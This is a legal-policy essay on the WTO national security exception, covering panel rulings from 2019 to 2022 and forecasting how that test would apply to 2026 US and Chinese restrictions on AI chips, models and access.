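Russia argued that the panel had no jurisdiction because Russia had invoked the security exception, and it did not answer Ukraine's claims. It also declined to describe the emergency directly. It put a "hypothetical question" about a neighbouring country with unrest, an uncontrolled border and departing refugees, then referred the panel to a Ukrainian report that mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in eastern Ukraine.

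The panel held that it could review the defence and that the existence of an emergency is a question of fact. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they raise military concerns or threaten public order. Without considering who was to blame, the panel found that the situation met this definition because the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia.

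The panel defined essential security interests as those relating to a state's basic functions of protecting its territory and people from outside threats and keeping order at home. Each country may generally define its own interests, but it must do so in good faith and explain them well enough to show that they are genuine. The further a situation is from armed conflict, the more detail the country must give. The panel found Russia's vague account "minimally satisfactory" because the conflict was so close to war.

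Finally, the panel asked whether the measures were so remote from the emergency that Russia could not plausibly have adopted them to protect its security interests. It found that they were not, so Russia won. Neither side appealed, and WTO members adopted the report on 26 April 2019. Russia called the outcome well balanced, even though the panel had rejected its argument about jurisdiction.

### Saudi Arabia and pirated broadcasts (2020)

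Saudi Arabia cut its diplomatic, consular and economic ties with Qatar in June 2017. A pirate service called beoutQ then began rebroadcasting sports channels belonging to beIN, a Qatari company. Qatar complained under TRIPS that Saudi Arabia had prevented beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers to enforce its rights and had failed to prosecute beoutQ.

Saudi Arabia invoked the security exception and refused to discuss Qatar's evidence. The panel checked the evidence itself and found breaches of TRIPS. It then applied the test from the Russian case and agreed with Saudi Arabia that severing all diplomatic and consular relations is the "ultimate state expression" of an emergency, according to *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2*, a post on the trade law blog IELP.

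The panel found that keeping beIN away from Saudi lawyers was a plausible part of Saudi Arabia's policy of ending all dealings with Qataris. It found no plausible link between that policy and sparing beoutQ from prosecution, which did nothing to end such dealings and also harmed rights holders from other countries. No panel has rejected any other measure as implausible. Saudi Arabia appealed, but it and Qatar restored relations in 2021 and later ended the dispute.

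### American steel and aluminium tariffs (2022)

In March 2018 the United States added tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium. It used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each brought a WTO complaint. In China's case the panel found that the tariffs exceeded the rates the United States had promised, and that the United States had breached the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule by exempting some countries, including Australia and Brazil.

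The United States argued that only it could judge its own security. Late in the case, it argued in the alternative that its published investigations showed that imports were displacing American steel, that this weakened the economy, and that the world had too much steelmaking capacity. According to the IELP Blog post, the United States told the panel that "essential security" extended to commercial and trade relations.

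The panel held that an emergency must be at least comparable to war in the gravity of its effect on international relations. Harm to American steelmakers was a domestic matter. Excess capacity was an international problem, but the documents the United States cited, from the G7, the G20's steel forum and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), showed governments working together on it. The defence failed because the panel found no emergency, so the panel did not need to ask whether the tariffs were a plausible way to protect American security.

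### The marking of Hong Kong goods (2022)

China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in June 2020. President Trump responded with an order ending much of the city's separate treatment under American law, and in August US customs required goods made there to be marked "China". Hong Kong, a WTO member in its own right, complained that goods from other members could still carry those members' names.

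The United States again argued that its decision was beyond review, and it cited the arrests of politicians and protesters in Hong Kong as a threat to its security. The panel accepted that values such as human rights and democracy can reflect essential security interests, according to Ishikawa (石川), in *米国・原産地表示要件*, a Japanese commentary on the case. It also accepted that an emergency need not begin in the territory of the country invoking the exception.

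The WTO panel then defined an emergency more strictly than the Russian panel had. The French and Spanish texts of GATT, which are equally authentic, refer to "grave" international tension. Reading them together with the English text, the panel concluded that relations must have reached "a breakdown or near-breakdown". It placed emergencies near the far end of a scale from friendly relations to complete rupture. The further a case is from war, the more the country invoking the exception has to explain.

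Relations over Hong Kong had not reached that point. American tariffs on Hong Kong's goods were much the same as before, and no WTO member had shown that it had cut diplomatic or economic ties (Chaisse and Olaoye, 2023, *United States—Origin Marking Requirement*). The United States lost the case. Little money was at stake, and Hong Kong's commerce secretary said the city had sued mainly to uphold its status as a separate customs territory.

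### The test that results

Once a panel finds a breach, a country that relies on the emergency clause has to satisfy three conditions:

1. **An emergency existed, and the country acted during it.** The panel decides this on the evidence. On the latest definition, relations must have broken down or nearly done so.
2. **The country has stated an essential security interest in good faith.** It chooses the interest, but has to describe it in more detail the less the situation resembles war.
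3. **The measure is not implausible as protection of that interest.** It fails only if it has little or nothing to do with the emergency.

If a defence meets these conditions, the panel does not ask whether the measure was necessary or whether a milder one would have worked, because the words "it considers necessary" leave that judgment to the country.

A defence based on military supply might face a different test. The panel in the Russian case noted that "relating to" in the general exceptions requires a close and genuine connection between means and ends. The GATT clause on military supply uses the same words. Read the same way, they would set a higher standard than plausibility, but the country would not have to prove an emergency.

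### Relabelling trade interests as security

The Russian panel said it would be a "glaring example" of bad faith if a country escaped the trading system's "reciprocal and mutually advantageous arrangements" by relabelling trade interests as essential security interests. The panel meant trade interests that the country had agreed to pursue within that system.

Access to foreign markets is the most obvious interest of that kind. Suppose Arcadia bans Ruritanian chatbots, promises to lift the ban once Ruritania admits Arcadian ones, and then tells a panel that the ban prevents espionage. The promise undermines the defence, because a Ruritanian chatbot would be just as able to spy after Ruritania opened its market. A panel could find that Arcadia had not stated a genuine security interest, or that a ban designed to open a market was implausible as protection against spies. Arcadia could lose on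 either ground even if the two countries were close to war.

During the drafting of the security exception in July 1947, an American negotiator warned against wording so broad that countries would adopt commercial measures "under the guise of security". The negotiator thought the draft balanced that risk against the need for real security measures.

No panel has yet rejected a security defence for relabelling a trade interest, however. The steel case came closest, since the American complaint about excess capacity was largely about Chinese subsidies, but the panel found no emergency and went no further. A government can also avoid the obvious mistake by leaving the promise out of its order and citing only espionage. The panel in the Russian case also did not hold that a commercial benefit defeats a genuine security reason.

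The panel was also lenient with Russia. It linked the emergency to Ukraine's decision to sign an agreement with the European Union and stay out of Russia's economic bloc, which was partly a decision about trade. One of the transit bans also enforced import bans that Russia adopted in response to foreign sanctions. The panel still saw nothing to suggest that Russia was using the exception to evade its obligations.

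### The American argument that the exception is self-judging

The United States maintains that a country alone decides whether the security exception applies. USTR's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2021), written for Norway's steel case, gives the full argument.

The argument that each country decides for itself starts with the wording of the security exception. "Nothing" in GATT prevents a country from taking "any action" that "it considers" necessary to protect "its" essential security interests. On this reading, "it considers" makes the country's own view of what is necessary decisive. The French and Spanish verbs, "estimera" and "estime", also express a belief rather than a fact. Supporters of this view also argue that what a country's interests are, and which of them are essential, are political questions that a panel cannot answer for it.

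The United States argues that the phrase "which it considers" governs the whole sentence, including the list of nuclear materials, military supply and emergencies. It reads the first two items, which come directly after the words "essential security interests", as illustrations of what such interests may be, and the emergency clause as a description of when a country might act. On this reading, the list is there to guide governments, and panels cannot enforce it.

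Other provisions support the American case. The general exceptions require measures to be "necessary", without adding "it considers". WTO rules on non-violation complaints, which a party can bring without a breach of an agreement, apply where a party "considers and a panel or the Appellate Body determines" that certain conditions exist. The negotiators therefore knew how to make a government's opinion reviewable, and did not do so in Article XXI.

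According to the United States, the drafting history supports the same reading. The first American draft, in 1946, lacked the words "it considers". In 1947 the United States moved the security clauses out of the list of general exceptions and proposed wording about what a member "may consider" necessary. When the chairman of the negotiations asked whether affected countries would have any redress, the American delegate said they could not claim a violation but could seek redress for lost benefits. Australia then withdrew its reservation.

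The United States concludes that a country harmed by a security measure should bring a non-violation complaint. That country could then win compensation, or permission to withdraw benefits of its own, without any ruling on the other side's security interests.

### The panels' answer

All the panels agreed with the United States about the word "necessary" but rejected its claim about the list. The panel in the Russia case reasoned that the list exists to limit a government's discretion, and that the limits would have no effect if the government could decide whether it met them. Each country's GATT obligations would then depend on "a mere expression of the unilateral will" of that country.

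The Hong Kong panel answered the American argument about grammar. The United States accepted that "taken in time of war" describes the action, because countries take actions, not interests. The American reading treats the other items on the list as continuing the phrase about interests, but the emergency clause therefore does not continue it. For "considers" to cover the emergency as well, the text would have to protect action that a country considers necessary "and to be" taken in time of war, and it does not contain those words. The more natural reading is that the country must consider the action necessary and that the action must, as a separate condition, fall within the list.

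The comparison with non-violation complaints is also weaker than it looks. It shows that the negotiators left something for a government to judge when they wrote "it considers", but not how much of the sentence those words cover.

Both sides rely on the negotiations of 1947. The panel in the Russian case cited a disagreement within the American delegation, some of whose members feared that other countries would abuse an unlimited exception. That group won a vote, and the American proposal that followed let each country decide whether a measure was necessary, but not whether the other conditions were met. At the July meeting the American delegate said that a general exception for security interests would "permit anything under the sun". The chairman's exchange about redress is the best historical evidence for the American position, but it concerned the remedy for a genuine security measure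 and does not settle who decides whether a measure is genuine.

The United States also relied on past practice, including a dispute with Czechoslovakia in the GATT's early years over American export controls. The panel in the Russian case surveyed what governments had said about Article XXI since 1947 and found no common understanding. It observed that governments invoking the emergency clause had mostly done so during armed conflicts or acute crises.

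Later American trade agreements support the panels' position as much as that of the United States. USTR argues that many of them leave security decisions to each government. The security clause of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, for example, does not list the situations in which it applies. But this also shows that governments can write a fully self-judging exception when they want one, which makes it harder to believe that the GATT's list has no legal effect.

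### Is the test too weak or too strict?

Some critics think panels review governments' security claims too leniently. In *Separating the political from the economic*, Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021) examined the economics of Russia's restrictions and concluded that the restrictions deserved closer scrutiny. They found the panel's reasoning on plausibility circular, but thought its reading of Article XXI fitted the article's legal design.

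Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis criticize panels for concentrating on when a country acts and paying little attention to what it does, even though the same measure can protect security or simply protect domestic companies. They suggest separating the aims that governments call national security and asking which policy suits each one.

Their example is an imaginary country, Patria, that wants secure supplies of semiconductors. If it only wants more domestic production, a subsidy is better than a tariff. Both can raise output by the same amount, but the tariff also makes chips more expensive for buyers. If Patria wants to depend less on imports, the tariff is better, because it reduces consumption as well as raising output. In their simple model, with straight supply and demand curves of equal slope, a subsidy has to be twice the size of the tariff to cut imports by the same amount. A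 government that says it only wants more domestic production, but blocks imports, has therefore chosen a more expensive method than necessary. The plausibility test would not rule this out, since it leaves the choice of method to the government.

Other critics think the emergency test is too strict, though it looked easy to meet in 2019. IELP Blog's *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* argued that any of America's military operations abroad at the time would qualify, and that the difficulty would be linking steel tariffs to them. The 2022 panels raised the standard. The blog's later post on the steel case objects that the panels treated the exception as a last resort and made no allowance for a government that takes security measures while still cooperating with others. Chaisse and Olaoye doubt that better evidence would have saved the American defence in the Hong Kong case.

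This criticism is strong for threats such as espionage or dependence on a rival's technology, which can grow for years while embassies stay open and trade continues. The Hong Kong panel reasoned that serious tensions are common, and an exception covering all of them would leave the rules with little effect. That is a good reason for a limit. But the panels counted continuing cooperation as evidence against an emergency, so a government that manages a rivalry carefully has a weaker defence than one that lets relations collapse. After a collapse, the lenient plausibility test lets a government do almost anything connected with the quarrel.

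Tightening the plausibility test and relaxing the emergency test would meet both criticisms. A country could act on a serious threat without breaking off relations, but it would have to show that the measure addressed the threat. In the Russian case, the EU argued for a somewhat stricter review than the panel adopted, including whether the measure could protect the stated interest and whether the government had considered the effects on other countries.

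### Which rulings bind anyone?

An adopted ruling binds only the parties to the dispute, and an appeal to the empty Appellate Body prevents adoption.

| Dispute | Did the panel find an emergency? | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's transit limits | Yes | Russia won | Adopted in April 2019 |
| Saudi Arabia and pirated broadcasts | Yes | Defence succeeded on legal counsel, failed on prosecution | Appealed, then settled |
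| American steel and aluminium tariffs | No | United States lost all four cases | United States appealed in January 2023 |
| Marking of Hong Kong goods | No | United States lost | United States appealed in January 2023 |

The 2019 report is therefore the only adopted ruling on the exception. It does not formally bind future panels, but they usually follow earlier reasoning unless they have a good reason not to. The stricter definitions of 2022 have less authority, although a panel may still find them persuasive. A government can still argue for the broader 2019 definition of an emergency, which includes "heightened tension or crisis".

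The United States does not accept that WTO panels may review members' security claims (USTR 2022). In March 2026 it proposed that members adopt a binding interpretation of the GATT, GATS and TRIPS exceptions. Each country would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether one of the listed situations existed. A panel would only record that the country had invoked the exception. Panels could then no longer check whether a country had relabelled some other interest as a security interest.

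The Trump administration's proposal goes further than the one the Biden administration made in December 2024, which directed affected countries to non-violation complaints. IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asks whether the Trump administration still regards such complaints as the proper remedy, because its paper does not mention them. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the American objection that countries may declare themselves "developing" to gain better terms. USTR answers that development is measurable, while only a country can judge its own security. That is more convincing for "essential security interests" than for "war", which outsiders can usually recognise.

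Members have not adopted the proposal. A two-day meeting of the WTO's General Council, its main decision-making body between ministerial conferences, ended without a decision on reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. Several governments, including the EU, Canada and Brazil, have argued before panels for some review, which makes the required three-quarters majority harder to reach.

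The United States hardly needs the new interpretation to protect itself while it can appeal any ruling against it to the WTO's Appellate Body. It has now blocked appointments to that body for the 100th time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. China and the EU both belong to the interim appeal arrangement, so they could still get a final ruling on each other's security defences.

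## Would a security defence cover the AI access rules of 2026?

No tribunal has ruled on a security defence for an AI access rule, so any answer is a forecast. The best guide is DS615, the WTO complaint China filed in December 2022 about American export controls on the advanced chips that AI models run on. That case is still pending.

### China's complaint about chip controls

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to send China advanced chips, parts for supercomputers and chip-making equipment, and its default was to refuse most applications. China challenged that rule along with the Export Control Reform Act and the Entity List, making two main claims under GATT. The first is that the United States gives other countries' buyers easier terms, in breach of the most-favoured-nation (MFN) clause, which covers exports as well as imports. The second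 is that the licences breach Article XI, which forbids governments to restrict exports by means other than duties and taxes and lists export licences as one such means.

China also makes some narrower claims, for example that the controls stop patent owners from licensing their inventions, and that American officials, before publishing the rule, told some chip companies to apply for licences. It also contrasts the about 2,800 items on the American control list with the roughly 1,800 that international agreements cover.

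As the United States tightened the controls, China expanded its complaint in February and September 2023 and again in January 2025. In the last revision, China objects to a licence requirement that applies to any company with a headquarters or parent in China, wherever the company operates. The November 2026 rule on remote access uses the same test.

The United States agreed to hold consultations, the talks that must come before a WTO lawsuit, but replied that national security is a political matter that the WTO cannot review. China could have asked for a panel 60 days after it complained, but it never has. It has little to gain from one, since the United States could appeal a loss to the Appellate Body, as it did over its tax credits, and that body has no members to hear the case. China also has export controls, and a ruling that narrowed the security exception would expose them to challenge.

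Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, concludes that whether the chip controls breach GATT is "a close call", mainly because no panel has decided a case like it. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that the United States licensed exports to some countries more readily than to others, and GATT members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. Cuba and Pakistan argued that the security exception overrode the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule, and the members never examined whether the licences would otherwise have breached that rule. South Korea complained in 2019 about Japanese controls on chip-making chemicals, but withdrew the case in 2023.

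The case for a breach seems stronger than that. Panels have held that a licence which officials may refuse is a restriction under Article XI, and in 1988 one ruled against Japan over delays of up to three months in licensing chip exports. The lack of rulings on security licences is mostly because governments are reluctant to sue over security. But a panel in a case about Chinese raw materials accepted in principle that a government may use licences to carry out a measure that an exception already justifies, provided that officials' discretion has limits. The legality of the American controls would then depend on the security exception.

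Jaffe rates that defence as somewhere between likely to succeed and a close call. He expects the United States to have most trouble with the emergency clause, which it relied on unsuccessfully in both the steel and Hong Kong cases. American and Chinese leaders still meet and make deals, so relations are far from the near-breakdown that the Hong Kong panel required. He therefore advises the United States to rely on the clause about military supply, which applies in peacetime.

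### When does a commercial chip supply an army?

AI chips are dual-use, meaning that both civilians and armed forces can use them. A chip built to military specifications might count among the "implements of war" that the military supply clause covers outright. The chips that cloud companies buy would have to qualify under the clause's second part, which covers other goods traded to supply a military establishment.

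Svetlicinii and Su (2024), in *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*, argue that this provision contains a "purpose test". Under this test, a government must show that the trade it blocks serves to supply an army, and that it had reason to believe so when it acted. Showing that an army could use the product is not enough.

The negotiations of 1947 support them. Australia wanted an exception for a country's long-term defence plans, and the American delegate objected that a country could restrict "almost anything in the world" on that ground. The negotiators settled on adding the words "directly or indirectly". Australia had asked whether the clause would cover iron ore that was sold first to ordinary smelters but would end up with a foreign army. The American delegate answered that it would if the exporting country was satisfied that the purpose was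 to supply a military establishment, "immediately or ultimately".

The United States gave an example of this reasoning in the Czechoslovak case. An exporter had declared that some ball bearings were for farm machinery, but American experts concluded from their size and precision that they were meant for aircraft or other military uses. That judgement concerned one shipment, whereas the chip controls cover almost every buyer with a Chinese headquarters.

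Svetlicinii and Su would apply the purpose test twice. A government could put an item on its control list if there was evidence of a possible military use, but to refuse a licence it would need reason to think that the particular shipment was meant for an army. On that approach, the United States could require Chinese companies to apply for licences but could not make refusal the default for all of them.

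Jaffe is more lenient. He cites reports that the Chinese military obtained commercial Nvidia chips despite the controls, and he thinks this probably brings even ordinary advanced chips under the clause. That inference goes too far, because reports that some chips reached the military are weak evidence about sales to a Chinese video-streaming company. But the United States can reply that China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages private companies to supply the military directly, so an exporter often cannot tell a civilian customer from a military supplier.

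The outcome may depend on how much evidence a panel requires. The information clause lets the United States withhold its intelligence, and armies rarely disclose what they buy. Svetlicinii and Su therefore expect panels to settle for evidence that officials checked who would use the goods. China also has reason to want this leniency, since it justified its own drone controls by the risk that buyers would convert high-performance civilian models to military use.

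The clause would not cover every American reason for the chip controls. When BIS tightened them in December 2024, an official also cited China's ability to repress human rights. Police surveillance is a serious concern, but a police force is not normally a military establishment.

The United States has a somewhat better than even chance of successfully defending the chip controls. The AI access rules of 2026 are further than the chip controls from the traditional case of a shipment to an army.

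### The June 2026 letter

The letter that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may not need a security defence. The main GATS duties protect foreign services and the companies that supply them, but not customers. Fable 5 is an American service, so these duties do not protect a Canadian who cannot subscribe to it. GATS also has no general ban on export restrictions like the one in GATT.

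Canada would have a better claim on behalf of Canadian companies that sell to Americans. Suppose a Toronto company used Fable 5 to process documents for clients in Ohio. The letter denied it a tool that its American rivals remained legally free to use, and the United States has promised to treat foreign suppliers of data processing the same as its own. The rivals lost the tool too, because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, but the order in the letter still discriminated between them.

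The United States would then have to identify an emergency. It had none with Canada or Britain, so its best argument would concern Russia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that the military intelligence services of countries including Russia would obtain the models. The war in Ukraine is a recognised emergency, and the Hong Kong panel accepted that an emergency can begin outside the territory of the country invoking it. American lawyers could add that a Russian officer can pose as a Canadian, and that Anthropic had no way to check. The United States would not have to show that a milder measure would have failed, so the breadth of the order would not automatically defeat the defence.

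The danger was real. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* cites Anthropic's account that a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. But the letter restricted access by nationality, which was a poor guide to who worked for a hostile service. It barred Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's own Canadian staff, while an intelligence officer with a false American identity could in principle have kept access.

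Appleton, writing the day after the letter, thought a panel reviewing good faith might well find the flaw in Fable 5 too minor to raise an essential security interest. He relied on Anthropic's description of the flaw, and Reuters had not yet reported Lutnick's concern about military intelligence. Keeping hacking tools from hostile intelligence services is clearly an essential interest. The United States would find it harder to explain why protecting that interest required excluding its allies' citizens.

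The GATS clause on military supply concerns services that provision a military establishment. Its wording would cover a narrower order, such as a ban on serving foreign military intelligence, but not a ban on serving Canadian lawyers.

Lutnick asked nothing of foreign governments in return for access, and he lifted the order after Anthropic improved its safeguards. One would expect a government acting on security grounds to do the same, so a panel would have little reason to suspect a hidden trade motive.

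If a complaint reached the security exception, the defence would probably fail for restrictions on allied nationals, because the United States would be using a conflict with Russia to justify a measure against everyone else. A panel that applied the plausibility test as leniently as the panel did in the Russian transit case might still accept the defence. A complainant's more immediate problem would be proving a breach.

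### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The remote-access rule restricts exports of chips rather than their rental, so GATT governs it and a breach is much easier to show. Exporters need a licence that officials may refuse, which Article XI forbids unless an exception applies. The rule also raises a most-favoured-nation (MFN) problem because it treats five named countries differently. A sale of advanced chips to a Brazilian company for a data centre in São Paulo needs a licence, while a sale to a buyer in Chile generally does not.

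The evasion that BIS wants to stop is a real problem. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that officials suspect Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. The rule also closes a gap. BIS (2026) had reminded exporters in its May guidance that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence to receive advanced chips even outside China, but renting the same chips in Malaysia had been much easier.

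Stopping evasion is only as justified as the controls being evaded. The United States would have to fall back on military supply, which is harder to argue here than in DS615 because the chip never reaches China. A Malaysian company keeps it and sells computing time, usually to a commercial customer, who might work for an army. The American delegate's phrase "immediately or ultimately" would help, but each extra step makes it harder to show that the purpose of the original sale was to supply an army.

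The threshold helps the United States because small Chinese customers fall below it, but the headquarters test does not, because it applies to a shopping website in the same way as to a weapons contractor. Morrison Foerster describes the wider policy as an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use for frontier AI, for both civilian and military purposes. If American officials described it that way to a panel, they would concede much of China's case.

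The United States drew finer distinctions in an earlier rule, from January 2026, which set conditions for licensing some chip sales to China. The buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, an independent laboratory must test the chips, and the applicant must list remote users with links to China, Russia and six other places (Federal Register, 2026). American lawyers could cite these conditions as proof that the government is concerned about military use and not about holding back Chinese industry. China could reply that if the government can check users individually, it does not need to treat them all as suspect. Much would therefore depend on how BIS decides applications under the November rule. If it approves customers who pass such checks, the rule comes close to the version of the purpose test that Svetlicinii and Su propose.

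#### A security control used as a bargaining chip

The November rule contains no reciprocity condition, but a recent bargain over another control might count against it. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Six weeks later it suspended the extension for a year, and in exchange China suspended its new controls on rare earths and promised general licences for exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), ten days before the remote-access rule took effect.

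China could argue that a government does not trade away protection it considers essential. The United States could answer that its weapons makers need those minerals, so it had exchanged one security benefit for another. This is a fair answer, and governments also give up military advantages for concessions in arms control treaties. China is in a weak position to press the point because it bargained with its own controls in the same deal. The episode would do more damage to the US defence if Washington later offered to drop the remote-access rule in return for soybean purchases.

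A security defence of the rule on Chinese customers has a roughly even chance of succeeding. The licence requirement for the five countries is harder to defend. Its exemption for buyers with American parent companies may reflect greater trust in those buyers' security, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

### An American ban on Chinese models

A general ban on hosted Chinese models would breach MFN and probably two other GATS duties, so the United States would need an exception. Officials could cite serious interests, such as keeping Americans' data from Chinese intelligence or preventing sabotage through a model that controls important systems. But the exception applies only in listed situations, and that would be the first obstacle.

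By declaring an emergency under IEEPA, the law on emergency economic powers, the president would satisfy American law but not the WTO's test. A WTO panel would look at relations between the two countries, which in 2026 included trade talks and work on a mechanism to report AI incidents. The United States could cite the broader 2019 definition of an emergency, but continuing cooperation would still weaken its case.

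The military supply clause could justify only some restrictions on Chinese models. It refers to "a military establishment" without specifying whose, so it could justify barring the models from companies that make weapons or run logistics for the Pentagon, but not from Airbnb's customer service.

A ban could also fit its stated purpose badly. Concern about data supports a ban on Moonshot's hosted service but not on Kimi K3's weights, which an American company can run without sending Moonshot any data. To ban the weights, the government would need evidence of another danger, such as hidden instructions that make a model write insecure code. Federal scientists can look for such dangers, and according to Just Security, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has already done a preliminary analysis of Kimi K3. If the government banned the weights without checking for these dangers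 and left comparable American weights alone, it would have trouble explaining its security interest convincingly.

A promise to lift the ban once China approved ChatGPT would further undermine the defence, as in the example of Arcadia's ban. Leaving the promise out of the order might not prevent this, since a panel can also read officials' speeches and testimony.

This defence would probably fail even without a reciprocity motive, and almost certainly with one. Narrower measures would be easier to defend. The government can generally refuse to buy Chinese models for its own use without needing an exception. It could also defend banning them from power stations as a measure to protect public order under the general exceptions, if it applied the same standards to every country's models.

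### China's draft export controls

China's draft applies to exports to every country, so it does not breach the MFN rule on its face. A complainant would have to rely on GATT's ban on export restrictions, which covers goods. If a panel treated model weights or technical files as goods, China's prohibitions and licences would breach that ban. If the panel treated them as services, the complainant would face the same gap in GATS as Canada would over the June letter.

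The proposed prohibitions are the easiest part to defend. Technology for AI agents that serve the armed forces is close to the core of what the military supply clause covers. China could cite the information clause to defend the proposed prohibition on models trained on sensitive national data. A model can reproduce parts of its training data, so handing over the weights might reveal secrets. No panel has decided whether the information clause can excuse an export ban, but the clause isn't limited to listed situations, and its wording leaves the judgement about disclosure largely to the country invoking it.

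Licences for less sensitive technology are harder to justify. China could not easily claim an emergency after its commerce ministry called the revision routine. It could argue, as it did for drones, that foreign armies might adapt civilian technology. But in DS615 China objects to US controls on "items for civilian use", and any complainant would cite that objection against it.

The draft names no target country and offers nothing in return for better treatment, which supports the view that China is acting in good faith. That view could weaken if China began using the catalogue to punish the United States. Jaffe describes China's December 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States as explicit retaliation for American chip controls. A similar ban on AI technology would single out one country, breach MFN if the technology counted as goods, and look like the "corresponding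 measures" that Chinese law allows in response to trade discrimination.

As drafted, the prohibitions would probably survive a challenge. The wider licence requirements might not, although a complainant would first have to show that trade rules on goods apply.

### Is distillation a security matter?

American officials have also argued for restricting Chinese models on the grounds that Moonshot allegedly distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described this as a property claim when he said that "open source is not open season on American IP".

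The facts are also in dispute. Moonshot denies the allegation, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted by Just Security, thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to matter. The dates support his view, since Fable 5 came out only five weeks before Kimi K3 and was switched off for almost three of those weeks. Moonshot could still have used older American models.

If a laboratory can reproduce a model's hacking skills by copying its answers, it can pass them to an army without the original's safeguards, and export controls on the model become much less effective. That is a reason to stop the copying, for example by closing suspicious accounts or limiting who may use the most dangerous models. But forbidding a hospital in Ohio to run Kimi K3 does not take any skill away from China. It protects Anthropic's sales, which is a legitimate interest but a commercial one, and a panel would suspect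 a government of relabelling it as security.

Just Security argues that using security powers to enforce a company's property rights is an abuse of those powers, and that the company should take its case to the US International Trade Commission. That remedy may not cover model weights, which are usually downloaded. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the commission's power over imported "articles" covers material things and not data sent electronically.

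Anthropic could instead sue in an ordinary court, but it might struggle there too. Distilling a model may break its terms of service, but the answers Anthropic sends to customers are hardly secret, and American copyright law does not protect text without a human author. Congress could fill these gaps with a law against unauthorised distillation.

GATT's general exceptions, which cover measures necessary to enforce intellectual property laws, would give such a law a more suitable defence. The government would have to show that a particular model infringed the law and apply the same standard to American and French developers. Anthropic's proposal is closer to a nationality rule. According to Just Security, the company opposes a blanket ban on open weights but wants policies against distillation by companies from "an authoritarian state seeking to overtake the US at the frontier". A rule confined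 to such companies would invite the objection that it punishes competition from China rather than copying.

### The four measures against the test

The estimates in the table assume that a panel follows the rulings of 2019 to 2022.

| Step | June 2026 letter | November 2026 chip rule | Ban on Chinese models | China's draft controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a breach? | Doubtful, because GATS barely limits service exports | Yes, very probably | Yes for hosted models; less certain for weights | Only if the technology counts as goods |
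| Is there an emergency? | With Russia, but not with allies and probably not with China | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Does military supply apply? | To military intelligence users only | Arguably | To defence contractors only | To defence technology |
| What interest does the government name? | Keeping hacking tools from hostile intelligence services | Stopping evasion of chip controls | Data security or sabotage, most likely | Protecting sensitive data and defence technology |
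| Does the scope fit? | Poorly, since it covers allies | Partly, since it covers civilian companies | Poorly, especially for weights run in the United States | Well for the prohibitions, less well for the licences |
| Is there a reciprocity motive? | None | None stated, but the United States has traded away a related control | Fatal if officials state one | None stated; retaliation would create one |
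| Likely result of a security defence | Fails for allied nationals | Roughly even | Fails | Succeeds for the prohibitions, doubtful for the licences |

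## Do reciprocal restrictions achieve what they are for?

Whether a restriction is legal doesn't determine whether it achieves its aims. Governments that restrict foreign AI, or foreigners' use of domestic AI, usually have one or more of four aims: to open the other country's market, to protect domestic companies, to deny a rival some capability, or to reduce their own exposure to foreign software. These aims can conflict. A ban meant to open a market has to end when the other country opens it, but domestic companies benefit from the ban only while it lasts.

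### The record of Section 301

Most of the evidence on opening markets comes from cases under Section 301, the American law on unfair foreign trade practices, which the United States used heavily before the WTO existed. Thomas Bayard and Kimberly Ann Elliott reviewed the cases from 1975 to 1994. The United States at least partly achieved its aims in 35 of the 72 they could assess, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes tariffs. A case could count as a partial success even when the disputed barrier remained, as when Japan kept its quotas on leather and lowered tariffs on other American goods instead. Bayard and Elliott thought that all the cases together might have raised American exports by only 1 percent a year.

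In *Determinants and Effectiveness of "Aggressively Unilateral" U.S. Trade Actions*, Elliott and Richardson (1997) extended the study to 87 cases and found 45 successes and 42 failures. In 30 of the failures, the other country made an agreement but then reversed it or failed to carry it out properly.

| Cases | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 45 of 87 | 52 percent |
| Barriers to goods at the border, such as tariffs and quotas | 20 of 27 | 74 percent |
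| Other barriers, such as subsidies and domestic regulations | 25 of 60 | 42 percent |
| Cases in which the United States actually retaliated (Bayard and Elliott's count) | 2 of 12 | 17 percent |

Countries that depended more on exports to the United States were more likely to concede. On average, the target countries' exports to the United States equalled 6.5 percent of their national income. A country about 7 percentage points above that average was roughly 13 percentage points more likely to concede. Public threats, including published lists of goods the United States would tax, made no measurable difference. Elliott and Richardson suggest the threats may only have increased resistance.

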